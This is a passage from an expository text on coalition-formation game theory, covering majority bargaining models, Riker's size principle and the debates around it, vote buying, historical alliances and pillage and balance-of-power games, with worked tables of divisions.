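3. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 other votes. The cheapest way to get them is to offer δ/n to that many players, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. The proposer keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

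4. This is more than half the prize, while waiting for another round would be worth only δ/n. The proposer therefore makes an offer that passes, as the first step assumed.

With three players, the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3 and one partner gets δ/3. As the players become more patient, these shares approach 2/3 and 1/3. The table gives the limits for larger groups.

| Players | Partners needed | Proposer's share | Each partner's share |
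|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 4 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 101 | 50 | 51/101 | 1/101 |

The proposer's share falls as the group grows, but rises relative to each partner's share. With 101 players, the proposer gets 51 times as much as any partner.

The division (2/3, 1/3, 0) is easy to overturn in the sense of the core, because players 2 and 3 together hold only 1/3. Player 3 would offer player 2 half the prize, but cannot do so before the vote, and the game ends if player 2 votes yes. If player 2 votes no in the hope of a better offer, player 3 might not be the next proposer, and even as proposer would offer only 1/3.

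#### Changing the order of moves

The shares depend heavily on the rules. Morelli considers a game in which a player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer but cannot include the previous proposer. Suppose every proposer offers a partner z. A partner who refuses could then offer z to the remaining player and keep 1 − z, so the partner will accept no less than 1 − z. The proposer offers exactly this minimum, so z = 1 − z, which gives z = 1/2. The bargaining still ends with a pair, but the two players share equally.

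Another change is to allow amendments before the vote. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) study a game in which one randomly selected player may either endorse the current proposal or replace it. An endorsed proposal goes to a vote, and approval still ends the game. To be sure of preventing an amendment, the proposer would have to give up much of their own share to satisfy everyone, even though only one player will get the chance to amend. The proposer therefore usually makes generous offers to some players and risks another player being selected.

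Agreement may then take several rounds. Britz and Gersbach find that the delay can reduce payoffs so much that all the players would have been better off, on average, if they had banned amendments before they knew who would propose. Smaller groups reach agreement sooner and divide the prize more equally. Victors in a conflict would probably find it hard to ban counteroffers, so their bargaining may resemble this version more than one where the first proposal goes straight to a vote.

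#### When players remember the past

The prediction also depends on the players ignoring what happened earlier. When they can respond to past behaviour, an equilibrium can support any division of the prize if there are at least five players and δ is between (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)) and 1, according to *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a set of class notes on the original paper. With five players, δ has to be more than 7/8.

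In such an equilibrium, the players sustain the agreed division by punishing anyone who departs from it. According to the notes, this requires everyone to know the full history of the bargaining, which is unrealistic if new members replace old ones. The threat of punishment may also be unconvincing if the players who have to carry it out gain nothing by doing so.

### When the last division stands until replaced

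A vote cannot end the bargaining if the players can vote again next year. In several models of this situation, the latest division remains in force until a majority replaces it. A new prize of 1 arrives in each period, like the yearly income from captured land, and a randomly selected player proposes how to divide it. If the proposal fails, the players divide the new prize the same way as the previous one.

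Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, found an equilibrium in which the proposer eventually takes the whole prize in every period, regardless of the first division or the players' patience. An earlier draft, *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001), explains how this happens. Suppose the standing division is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

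- If player 1 gets to propose, player 1 claims everything and player 3 votes yes.
- If player 2 gets to propose, player 2 claims everything and player 3 votes yes.
- If player 3 gets to propose, player 3 offers player 2 the same 0.3 as before and keeps 0.7. Player 1 is now the one with nothing.

Player 3 votes for these proposals despite getting nothing from them. Player 3 already has nothing, and the change leaves another player with nothing too. If player 3 becomes the next proposer, that player will vote for player 3's proposal without being offered a share, whereas under the old division player 3 would have had to offer one.

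In each period there is a 2/3 chance that player 1 or player 2 proposes and takes everything. Every later proposer can also take everything, because one of the other players always has nothing to lose by agreeing. From any starting division, the expected time until this happens is at most 2.5 periods.

Only three divisions ever occur, each giving the whole prize to a single player, so the players no longer wander over all possible divisions as McKelvey's theorem seemed to imply they would. In each period, the player who has the prize has a 1/3 chance of proposing again and keeping it. But the prize keeps changing hands, so no division is permanent.

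Each player gets the whole prize a third of the time, so the average share is 1/3. Equal thirds in every period would give the same average without the risk. In this equilibrium, far-sighted players behave in the long run like players who care only about the present, although they might be expected to prefer moderation to avoid that risk.

#### Larger groups and a permanent proposer

In 2007, Kalandrakis found a similar equilibrium for five or more players, in which the proposer takes everything in each period from the third onward, if not sooner. The players need not have equal chances of proposing, so we can ask whether far-sighted voters would resist McKelvey's agenda setter, who could lead short-sighted voters anywhere.

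They do not resist for long. In one of Kalandrakis's examples, player 1 is the only one who ever proposes and starts with nothing, while four others have 1/4 each. Player 1 picks two of the four at random and offers each 1/(2(2 − δ)). If δ is 0.9, this comes to about 0.45 each, and player 1 keeps only 0.09. The other two get nothing, and from the next period on, player 1 can use their votes to take the whole prize every time.

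The two partners accept because the offer is just good enough, even though they know that they will receive nothing later. A partner who refused would keep 1/4 for another period but, being replaceable, would then have only an even chance of receiving the same offer again.

#### Why a compromise might last

Kalandrakis's result depends on how much more the players value the whole prize than part of it. The three-player model and the main results for larger groups assume that doubling a share doubles its value. Kalandrakis shows that the equilibrium can break down if additional amounts are worth much less. A player who gets most of the prize's value from the first third would rather have that third every year than a one-in-three chance at all of it.

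The equilibrium is not the only one. Kalandrakis mentions a 1987 model by Epple and Riordan in which three players take turns proposing. Epple and Riordan found at least two radically different sequences of divisions that the players could sustain.

The stable set of even splits shows how an agreement could last even when twice the share is worth twice as much. Suppose players 1 and 2 have a standing agreement on (1/2, 1/2, 0). Everyone expects that if the players abandon an even split, they will return to one in the next period. They also expect the player with the largest share after the uneven split to be left out, unless that player is the proposer.

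Player 3 now offers player 2 nearly everything. If player 2 accepts, the gain lasts for one period. After that, player 2 has a 1/3 chance of proposing and securing 1/2 for good, and a 2/3 chance of getting nothing for good. The average future share is 1/6. Weighting the present period by 1 − δ and the future by δ, player 2 should refuse if

1/2 > (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 1/6

which is true when δ is more than 3/5. A fairly patient player would therefore turn down even the largest bribe.

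Player 3's one other option is to offer player 1 the 1/2 that player 1 already receives. Player 1 would then be indifferent between the two partners, and the agreement lasts only if player 1 stays with player 2. In Kalandrakis's equilibrium, indifferent players vote for change. Even a small loss from switching would make them stay.

Britz and Gersbach list several later papers that reached similar conclusions in more general settings. Anesi (2010) proved that far-sighted voters can settle on any stable set of a voting game when the last decision stands. Bowen and Zahran (2012) found an equilibrium in which more than a bare majority can keep receiving shares. This equilibrium requires a first division that is not too unequal and players who are neither too patient nor too impatient.

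Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* shows that when one player has a veto, the standing division eventually gets arbitrarily close to giving that player everything, whatever it was at first. This takes longer if the players are patient or if the veto player has fewer chances to propose. Nunnari also finds that when players are impatient enough, giving everything to the veto player is the only stable division. It is also the only division in the core.

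### Which rules bring the bargaining to an end

The table compares the outcomes for three patient players who each want as large a share as possible. Any two of them can win, except in the last row.

| Rule | Does the bargaining end? | Resulting division |
|---|---|---|
| Approval is final, with no amendments | Yes, at once | 2/3 for the proposer, 1/3 for one partner |
| Approval is final, and a player who refuses proposes next, without the previous proposer | Yes, at once | 1/2 each for two players |
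| Approval is final, with amendments | Yes, but often after a delay | Depends on who proposes and who endorses |
| The last division stands, and indifferent players vote for change | No | Everything for each new proposer |
| The last division stands, and players expect anyone who breaks an even split to be left out | Yes, if indifferent players stay with their partners | 1/2 each for two players |
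| The last division stands, and one player has a veto | It gradually settles | Nearly everything for the veto player |

Making approval final does the most to end the bargaining, but it is also the hardest rule to apply to a seizure. A parliament can refuse to reopen a budget until next year. But if players 2 and 3 have just helped seize a prize by force, they don't need anyone's permission to make a new offer, and any pair strong enough to take the prize can also ignore a rule about whose turn it is.

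An agreement among victors could still be final for physical reasons. They might use up the prize before anyone can reopen the division, or a second fight might destroy more than the attackers could gain. If the prize is durable, like land, and fighting over it destroys little, the models with a standing division fit better. Whether the players then stop reopening the division depends on what they expect to happen to someone who breaks an agreement.

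## How large a coalition should win?

With three equally strong players, a winning coalition has two or three members, and two members can each get a larger share than three could. With more players, there are more possible sizes for a winning coalition. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker argued that players recruit partners only until they have just enough strength to win. He called this the size principle.

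### Riker's argument

Riker first stated the principle as a result in game theory, in a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* reproduces. Only minimum winning coalitions occur if a game meets four conditions:

- It is zero-sum, so whatever some players gain, others lose.
- Players can make side payments to one another.
- Players are rational.
- Players have perfect information.

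Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"*, explains how Riker used the terms "rational" and "side payments". A rational player chooses the action with the larger payoff and, in politics, wants to win. Side payments include promises about future policy and even threats of reprisal.

Suppose five equally strong players hold 20 each, and any three of them can seize everything the others have.

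| Number of winners | Total seized | Gain per winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Three players can already win, so a fourth member adds nothing. The fourth keeps its own 20, which the other three could have seized, and takes 5 of what they seize from the fifth player. A coalition of all five has nobody left to take from, so Riker considered it worthless.

Riker also allowed for games in which extra members raise a coalition's total up to a certain size, and each new member beyond that lowers it. In these games, his argument rules out coalitions larger than that size.

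Outside a model, people rarely know exactly how much support they need. Riker therefore gave a second version of the principle for real situations, which says that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". He predicted that the less they know, the larger the coalitions they will try to form.

Riker's example has 101 players, and a coalition of 51 can win. Two blocs, each with 48 loyal members, compete for five independent players. Each bloc needs three of the five but does not know what the other bloc has arranged with them. Riker concluded that a bloc should make offers to four or five.

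To see why, suppose that each independent player has an 80 per cent chance of accepting an offer, regardless of what the others do. A bloc that approaches only three players gets all three 51 per cent of the time. At least three accept 82 per cent of the time if it approaches four, and 94 per cent of the time if it approaches five. Approaching five may leave the bloc with 53 members, two more than it needs, but gives it a much better chance of winning. Damiani objects that Riker never showed why the bloc shouldn't simply make better offers to three players.

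### Minimal and minimum winning coalitions

A minimal winning coalition would lose if any member left. A minimum winning coalition is the smallest winning coalition, counted by members or by total weight. The two are the same when all players are equally strong, but they can differ when some have more weight.

Suppose parties A, B, C, D and E have 5, 40, 26, 25 and 4 seats in a 100-seat parliament, and 51 votes win. There are three minimal winning coalitions.

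| Coalition | Seats | Shares in proportion to seats |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 66 | B 61%, C 39% |
| B and D | 65 | B 62%, D 38% |
| C and D | 51 | C 51%, D 49% |

Parties A and E are dummy players, meaning that neither ever turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Even if both join B, the three parties have only 49 seats in total.

Only the coalition of C and D is a minimum winning coalition. None of the three coalitions has surplus members, so dropping them cannot explain why C and D would join together. The explanation requires a rule for sharing the prize. If coalition partners divide it in proportion to their seats, C gets 51 per cent with D but only 39 per cent with B, and D gets 49 per cent with C but only 38 per cent with B. C and D therefore prefer each other, and the largest party gets nothing.

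Proportional sharing is known as Gamson's rule, after the sociologist William Gamson, who used it in a 1961 theory of coalitions. *Coalition formation theories revisited* (Chua and Felsenthal, 2006) calls the resulting prediction the Gamson–Riker minimum size principle.

The prediction fails if B will accept less than its proportional share of 61 per cent, and B has no reason to insist on that share when the alternative is nothing. It could offer C 60 per cent and keep 40. Any two of B, C and D can win, so without a fixed sharing rule they are playing the three-player majority game again. In Morelli's model each of the three would demand half the prize, and C and D would have no more reason to choose each other than to choose B. Riker's reasoning about surplus members explains why A and E get nothing, but explaining B's exclusion requires Gamson's rule.

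Riker found a real example in the American presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825. Each of the 24 states had one vote, so a candidate needed 13. In Riker's reconstruction, as Damiani reports it, John Quincy Adams at one stage had 9 states, Andrew Jackson had 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay had 4 each. Clay was no longer a candidate but could transfer his support. His 4 states would give Adams exactly 13 but Jackson only 11, so Clay and Jackson would have needed Crawford as well. Clay joined Adams and became Secretary of State. The result fits the size principle, although Clay's disagreements with Jackson could also explain his choice.

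### Can a surplus member pay to stay?

Riker considered how much the other members would gain by expelling a surplus partner. In *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Butterworth (1971) asked how much that partner would give up to stay.

In *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, Damiani sets out Butterworth's example of five equally strong players. If three players win, they gain 30 in total and the two losers lose 15 each. If four win, they gain only 20 in total and the single loser loses 20.

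| Outcome | Players 1, 2 and 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players win | 10 each | −15 | −15 |
| Four players win and share equally | 5 each | 5 | −20 |
| Four players win, and player 4 pays the other winners 6 each | 11 each | −13 | −20 |

Players 1, 2 and 3 would expel player 4 if the four shared equally. But player 4 would rather lose 13 inside the coalition than 15 outside it, and the others would rather have 11 than 10. They can therefore agree on a coalition of four, which the size principle rules out.

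Butterworth concluded that the theory limits the number of players who can gain (three in this example) but not the size of the winning coalition. Player 4 is a member in name but pays the others for protection.

Riker replied that Butterworth's division gives players 1, 2 and 3 a total of 33, while a coalition of three is worth 30 under the rules of the game. The two figures are consistent, because a coalition's worth is what it can get without outside help, and player 4 is helping. But the extra 3 makes the arrangement vulnerable, because players 4 and 5 lose 33 between them and would lose only 30 if they acted together. If they split that loss into 12 and 18, both would do better than under Butterworth's division.

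#### Shepsle's test of stability

In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Shepsle (1974) argued that neither side could settle the question without first saying which outcomes count as stable. He started from a stable set in which three players gain 10 each and the other two lose 30 between them, each losing between 10 and 20.

The stable set does not specify which players form the winning coalition. Shepsle required every coalition that forms to receive at least its worth, so a coalition of four must receive at least 20. If three members gain 10 each, the fourth can lose no more than 10. Player 5 can limit its own loss to 20 by acting alone, so the fourth member must cover at least 10 of the 30 gained by the other three, and therefore loses exactly 10. A coalition of four can therefore support only the extreme divisions in the set, where one loser loses 10 and the other loses 20.

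Shepsle then applied a test of objections and counter-objections similar to the one that defines the bargaining set. Damiani reports that those extreme divisions failed the test. In the divisions that passed, three winners shared the gains equally and two losers shared the losses equally.

This supported the size principle, but only for five-player games. Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith also found technical faults in the test. For example, Shepsle let players in different coalitions object to one another, which the theory of the bargaining set does not allow.

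Shepsle (1974) replied to Butterworth in *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* that the excluded player can offer bribes too. Player 5 stands to lose 20 but would gain 10 as an equal member of a new coalition of three, so it could give up as much as 30 to get in. It could offer players 1 and 2 a gain of 20 each and accept a loss of 10 itself. All three would prefer this to Butterworth's division. The new coalition has three members instead of four, but it is no safer, because the two players left out can make offers of their own. Shepsle therefore thought that bargaining pushed coalitions towards the minimum size but did not keep them there.

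#### When the losers gain by uniting

Butterworth's example depends on how much the losers can save by combining. Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, turned this into a general condition for symmetric games, in which a coalition's worth depends only on its number of members. Only minimum winning coalitions can be expected if the players outside them have no reason to form coalitions among themselves. Otherwise, larger winning coalitions are possible.

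The game in which each player holds 20 and the losers lose everything meets Frohlich's condition. A loser loses 20 whether or not another loser helps. Suppose a fourth player wants to stay in the winning coalition. The first three could gain 13.3 each without it but only 5 each when four share equally, so the fourth player must pay them 8.3 each, or 25 in total. This payment turns its own gain of 5 into a loss of 20, the same amount it would lose if they expelled it.

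In Butterworth's game, two losers lose 30 in total instead of 40, perhaps because they can defend some of their resources together. Expelling player 4 then brings the others only 10 more, but player 4 could lose as much as 20 if left entirely alone. Player 4 could therefore offer the others a payment they would accept to keep it in the coalition.

In *Hollow Victory*, Hardin (1976) reached a similar condition, that Riker's argument works for a symmetric game only if losing coalitions never do better than their members could do separately. The general argument is flawed because expelling a member can raise a coalition's total while leaving the remaining members with less. If player 4 pays the others 13 and expelling player 4 raises the total by only 10, the remaining members lose 3.

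The division of captured resources satisfies the condition if the winners can take everything however the losers organise themselves, but not if the losers can save part of their resources by defending them together. Some losers might then prefer to give up some resources to join the winning coalition.

Hardin also thought that Riker's and Butterworth's principles were unsuitable for large bodies. Votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violated the size principle, and more than a fifth were nearly unanimous. These votes do not necessarily refute a theory about zero-sum games, because passing a law can benefit most members at once. Hardin concluded that the House does not usually play the kind of game to which the principle applies.

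#### McKelvey and Smith's proof

McKelvey and Smith gave a more general proof in an unpublished 1975 paper, which Damiani describes. They assumed that a coalition is stable only if every group inside it receives at least what that group could get by itself. This is in effect the test for the core applied inside the coalition, and it leaves out offers from outsiders.

For equally strong players, the proof compares gains per member, as Ray's test for the core does. If m players are enough to win, a larger winning coalition of s players is unstable when a coalition of m gains more per member:

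v(m)/m > v(s)/s

Here v(m) and v(s) are the total gains of coalitions with m and s members. In Butterworth's example, a winning coalition of three gains an average of 10 per member and a winning coalition of four gains an average of 5, so no coalition of four is stable.

Side payments do not help. Under Butterworth's division, players 1, 2 and 4 receive 11, 11 and −13, for a total of 9. Player 4 is paying to stay, and player 3 is one of those who receive the payments. But players 1, 2 and 4 could expel player 3 and obtain 30, which would leave all three better off if they divided it as, for example, 16, 16 and −2.

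The proof also covers games in which players have different weights but every winning coalition takes the same fixed prize. The reasoning about veto players then applies inside the coalition: if the other members can win without a player, that player must get nothing. For instance, Party A could join C and D only if it accepted a share of zero. When players are equally strong, no member of an oversized coalition is necessary, so no oversized coalition can be stable.

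The proof restores the size principle for a large class of games, but the winning coalition in these games is still not secure, because an excluded player can offer one of the winners more.

Riker himself came to accept that the bargaining set was relevant. In *The Minimum Winning Coalition* (1977), he credited Smith with pointing this out.

### Why a leader might want extra partners

So far, the only reason for an oversized coalition has been that a surplus member pays to belong. Someone building a coalition can also pay members to join. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two competing vote buyers. One makes offers first, and the loser always gets a last chance to win over members of the winning coalition. The paper finds that a minimal winning coalition is generally not the cheapest to buy.

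Suppose five voters have no preference of their own, and three votes win. The rival can spend up to 1 and can buy unpaid voters' votes for almost nothing. The first buyer must pay enough that the rival cannot afford a majority.

| Voters the first buyer pays | How many of them the rival needs | Payment per voter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

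If the first buyer pays only three voters, the rival needs just one of them, so each must receive 1. If the first buyer pays all five, the rival needs three of them, so 1/3 each is enough. The difference is much greater with 101 voters, where protecting a bare majority costs 51 and paying everyone costs slightly less than 2.

The first buyer needs money from elsewhere, or a prize that is worth more to it than to the rival. If both compete for the same prize of 1 and must make all their payments out of it, the first buyer cannot afford 5/3. Giving every majority of five equal players the 1 it could seize would also take a total of 5/3. Buying extra partners therefore removes the instability of an empty core only if someone brings in additional resources.

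The game theorist Robert Aumann gave another reason to avoid a bare majority in an interview that Chua and Felsenthal quote. Any member of a minimal winning coalition can make it lose its majority by leaving, so the leader has no more power than the smallest partner. Aumann suggested that the leader would choose the coalition in which the leader's Shapley value was largest. In a voting game, a player's Shapley value is the probability that the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one when players join in random order.

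In the parliament where four parties have 45, 25, 15 and 12 seats and 51 votes win, suppose the largest party forms a coalition with the smallest. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the party with 15 seats joins them, the largest party needs either partner but not both. Its value rises to 2/3, and each partner's is 1/6. The largest party can now threaten to replace one partner with the other.

The first partner has good reason to resist this because its own value falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Aumann's hypothesis assumes that the leader can choose the coalition without the partner's agreement. It also predicted actual cabinets less well than the minimum size principle, according to Chua and Felsenthal.

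An extra partner might still be useful if it protected the others from later expulsion. Riker assumes that the game ends when the prize is divided, so such protection has no value in his argument.

### Coalitions that shrank after victory

The version of the size principle that allows for uncertainty is hard to test, because one can always explain an oversized coalition by saying that its leaders were unsure how much support they needed. Damiani explains that Riker addressed this problem by looking for coalitions that included nearly everyone. Their leaders must have known they had more partners than they needed, so the principle predicts that they would have tried to get rid of some.

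One of Riker's cases is the United States after the War of 1812, when the Federalist Party almost disappeared. Nearly everyone was left in the Democratic-Republican Party, which then broke into factions. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, almost everybody claimed to support him. Riker argued that Jackson drove out some of these supporters because a party with so many conflicting interests could not satisfy any of them. This differs somewhat from the argument that a smaller coalition leaves each member a larger share of a fixed prize, since supporters who want incompatible policies can cause trouble even if they ask for no share of the prize.

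Riker also pointed to wartime alliances that fell apart after total victory, in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, and to independence movements that split after they won. Hardin describes this evidence as anecdotal. The collapse of a wartime alliance is consistent with the size principle, because the victors have no enemy left to take from and can gain only at one another's expense. But allies may also separate because they have achieved the one aim they shared.

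Two of the victors over Napoleon went further and allied with the country they had defeated. At the Congress of Vienna, Austria and Britain quarrelled with Russia, which wanted most of Poland, and Prussia, which wanted all of Saxony. On 3 January 1815, Austria and Britain signed a secret defensive alliance with France against Prussia and Russia. Prussia eventually settled for part of Saxony.

France was useful because it still had an army and could tip the balance between the two pairs of victors. In this respect it resembled the excluded player in the three-player game. The resemblance is incomplete because Austria and Britain, besides wanting larger shares, worried about how powerful Russia and Prussia would become if they got the land. When Napoleon returned to power in March 1815, the four victors again had a common enemy and reunited.

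## What changes when the resources taken also give power?

In the majority game, any two players can win whether they own everything or nothing, so a share of the prize has no effect on the next fight. Shares did matter at the Congress of Vienna, because Austria and Britain feared what Russia and Prussia could do with more land. Factories and computing power can also help their owners win again. A player who gains enough of them may no longer need partners, and players who have lost theirs may not be worth recruiting.

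### Pillage games

The economist James Jordan built a theory of such conflicts in *Pillage and property* (2006). In a pillage game, any coalition can take resources from a less powerful one, at no cost and with no risk of failure. Its power depends on who its members are and on what they own. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, list the three requirements that Jordan placed on any measure of power:

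- A coalition never becomes weaker by adding a member.
- It never becomes weaker when some members get richer and none gets poorer.
- It becomes stronger when all its members get richer.

One division can overturn another if the players who would gain are more powerful than the players who would lose. Only their power before anything changes hands counts. Players whose shares would stay the same take neither side, and the change fails if the two sides are equally powerful.

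A characteristic function cannot describe this game, because what a coalition can take depends on what its members already own.

### When wealth is the only source of power

Suppose three players divide a prize of 1, and a coalition's power is the total its members own. At (1, 0, 0), players 2 and 3 have no power even together, so they cannot take anything from player 1.

At (1/2, 1/2, 0), players 1 and 2 could each gain only by taking from the other, and neither can because they are equally powerful. In the majority game, player 3 could upset this division by offering player 2 a larger share. When resources also give power, that offer fails because players 2 and 3 together have a power of 1/2, the same as player 1.

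The core consists of the divisions in which every share is 0, 1/2 or 1. Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, gives a short proof that it contains no others, however many players there are. If a player has more than half the prize but not all of it, that player can rob everyone else. If a player has something but less than half, the others have more than half between them and can take that player's share.

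The bargaining can end even without a rule that makes agreements final. If three players start with equal shares, two of them can take the other's share and reach (1/2, 1/2, 0), which nobody can then change.

#### A stable division outside the core

The division (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is not in the core because player 1 is stronger than player 2 and can take player 2's share while player 3 stays neutral, which gives (3/4, 0, 1/4). Yet Jordan proved that (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) belongs to the game's only stable set, which has nine members: (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and their reorderings.

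No division in this set overturns another. The first two kinds are in the core, so no division overturns them. The table shows the check for the third kind, starting from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

| Change to | Power of those who gain | Power of those who lose |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Player 1: 1/2 | Players 2 and 3: 1/2 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | Players 2 and 3: 1/2 | Player 1: 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Player 2: 1/4 | Player 3: 1/4 |
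| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | Player 2: 1/4 | Player 1: 1/2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Player 2: 1/4 | Players 1 and 3: 3/4 |

The gainers are never stronger than the losers, and the remaining cases only swap players 2 and 3.

For every division outside the set, some division in it is an improvement that the gainers can impose. There are three cases:

1. If one player has more than half but not everything, that player can take the rest and reach (1, 0, 0).
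2. If one player has exactly half and the other two have unequal amounts, the richer of those two can take everything from the poorer. Two players then have half each.
3. If everyone has less than half, any two players together have more than half. They can take the third player's share and end up with half each.

For any number of players, the stable set consists of the divisions in which every share is either 0 or one of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Equal quarters among four players are therefore stable, but equal thirds among three are not. Three of the four players could rob the fourth, but they would then hold a third each, and each would risk being robbed by the other two. The stable set for four players contains 35 divisions, and all four players keep something in 13 of them.

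### How later moves deter the first theft

At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), player 3 loses nothing when player 1 robs player 2. But player 1 then has 3/4 and can rob player 3 as well. If player 3 foresees this, it has reason to help player 2 before the first theft. Players 2 and 3 together have 1/2, which equals player 1's power, so the theft fails.

Jordan expressed this reasoning through a forecast, shared by all the players, of the division that will follow from each possible starting point. A consistent forecast can include a theft only if the players who gain from the final outcome are stronger than those who lose from it, and a division can last under it only if no such theft is possible. *Pillage and property* shows that every stable set consists of the divisions that last under some consistent forecast. Kerber and colleagues describe this as an equivalence between stable sets and the core for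 farsighted players.

Jung contrasts Jordan's approach with those of Xue (1998) and of Konishi and Ray (2003), which also assume farsighted players but concentrate on what the attackers foresee. Under those theories, unlike Jordan's, play can move from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (3/4, 0, 1/4) and then to (1, 0, 0). The approaches differ on whether player 3 can react in time. If player 1 can rob player 2 quickly or secretly, player 3 will face an opponent who already has 3/4.

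The protection also depends on an exact tie. If player 1 has 0.51 and the others have 0.245 each, player 1 can take everything. If player 1 has 0.49 and the others have 0.255 each, any two players can rob the third.

### Strength that nobody can take away

Players may also draw strength from sources other than wealth, such as a large population or a good location. In the measure Jordan called strength in numbers, each member adds its share of the prize plus a fixed amount v to the coalition's power. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) discusses this and several other measures, including one in which a coalition is only as powerful as its richest member. The table gives the core for three players.

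| Power of a coalition | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|
| Total wealth | Everything to one player, or half each to two |
| Total wealth plus v for each member, with v above 0 and up to 1 | Everything to one player |
| Total wealth plus v for each member, with v above 1 | None |
| Wealth of the richest member | Everything to one player, half each to two, or equal thirds |

In the second and third rows, a player who owns everything has a power of 1 + v, and the other two together have 2v. The owner is safe only if v is at most 1. With n players, the limit is 1/(n − 2), so in a group of twelve, the others can overthrow a sole owner if each has a fixed strength of just over 1/10. An equal split between two players is even less stable, because an excluded player with any fixed strength above zero can break the tie.

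In the last row, joining forces does not make anyone stronger, so two players with a third each cannot rob the other one.

When v is above 1, a coalition's size matters more than its wealth, and the results of the majority game hold again. The only stable set for three players consists of the three even splits between two of them. Rowat and Kerber prove the same for every three-player pillage game that has an empty core and in which power does not depend on the players' identities. For larger groups, Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) shows that exactly one stable set treats all players alike when the number of players is odd, and it is the same set as in the ordinary majority game. When the number is even, no stable set does.

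#### When players differ in strength

Kerber and colleagues give three players different fixed strengths a, b and c, from strongest to weakest. The core is empty if 1 + a is less than b + c, which means the other two could overthrow the strongest player even if that player owned everything.

In that case the only possible stable set consists of the three even splits, and it exists only if a − c is at most 1/2. Strengths of 2, 1.8 and 1.6 meet both conditions, and the strongest player gets no more than half. If a rises to 2.2, the core is still empty but there is no stable set. When the other two players have half each, the weakest has a power of 2.1, so the strongest, with 2.2, can take that half alone.

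When the core is not empty, there are only two situations in which a stable set includes a division that leaves everyone with something. Either no player has fixed strength, or only one player does and the amount is at least 1/3 but less than 1. The table covers games in which b and c are both 0.

| Fixed strength of the strongest player (a) | Divisions in the stable set | Divisions in which everyone keeps something |
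|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Above 0 but below 1/3 | No stable set | |
| At least 1/3 but below 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a is 1/2, the only division that includes everyone is (1/4, 3/8, 3/8). The strongest player's total power is then 1/4 + 1/2, which equals the combined power of the other two. Because this player has extra strength, they must have less wealth for the two sides to balance. If a is above 1, the strongest player takes everything.

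If two or more of the three players have fixed strength, no stable set leaves all three with something. For many combinations of strengths, no stable set exists, so the theory does not predict who will lose.

Kerber and colleagues suspect the cause is their assumption that each extra unit of wealth adds the same amount of power. If players have no fixed strength and each player's power is instead the square root of their wealth, the stable set contains (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Everyone keeps something, but the richest player has four times as much as each of the others.

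### How threatened states can buy safety

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook study a similar problem among states. They assume that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. They treat each country's resources as its weight, and a coalition wins if it has more than half the total.

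A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. Otherwise it is inessential, which makes it a dummy player. When there are three states and none has half the resources, all three are essential because any two of them can win together.

Suppose that the states have resources (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), and states 1 and 2 threaten state 3. Neither state 1 nor state 2 will let the other end up with more than half, since the larger state could then destroy the smaller one. The only safe way for them to divide everything is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), in which state 1 gains 0.1.

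State 3 can offer state 1 the same 0.1 without a fight, which results in (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). State 1 then has as much as it could safely get from the attack, and state 2 cannot win without state 1. State 3 loses two-fifths of its resources but survives.

State 3 must give state 1 exactly enough to bring it to half of the total resources. If state 3 gives less, state 1 can still gain by attacking. If it gives more, state 1 will have over half the resources and can destroy both of the others. At exactly half, any further demand from state 1 would threaten both states 2 and 3, which together are strong enough to resist.

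Each of the three states can protect itself in this way.

| Threatened state | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 to state 1 | (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) |
| 2 | 0.1 to state 1 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 1 | 0.15 to state 2 | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |

An inessential state cannot bring the largest state up to half of the total resources and still have something left. If it could, the two would together have more than half, so the smaller state would be essential. For example, if four states have 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05, the smallest is inessential, and it would need 0.1 to bring the largest up to half. The other states can divide an inessential state's resources without needing its help against one another.

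An essential state may have too few resources to bring the largest state up to half of the total. If five states have 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the smallest is essential because it can complete a winning coalition with the largest and one other. But it would have to transfer 0.2 to bring the largest up to half, and it has only 0.1. Instead, it has to offer to join a rival coalition that cannot win without it.

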